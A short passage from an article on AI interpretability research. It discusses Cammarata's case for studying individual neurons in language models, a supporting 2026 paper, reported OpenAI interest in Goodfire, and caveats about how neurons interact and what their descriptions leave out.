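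If Cammarata is right, the field stopped studying neurons directly for a bad reason, and could return to something like the original Circuits programme with AI agents running the experiments. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports him. It found that neurons in language models can be described briefly and that their activity is predictable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

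Altman's interest isn't evidence that the neurons are clean, and Goodfire has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if most neurons have clear descriptions, researchers will still have to explain how they work together, which ARC couldn't do for a network with only 16 neurons. They will also have to find what the descriptions omit. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado that has a second, rare mode for tornadoes.
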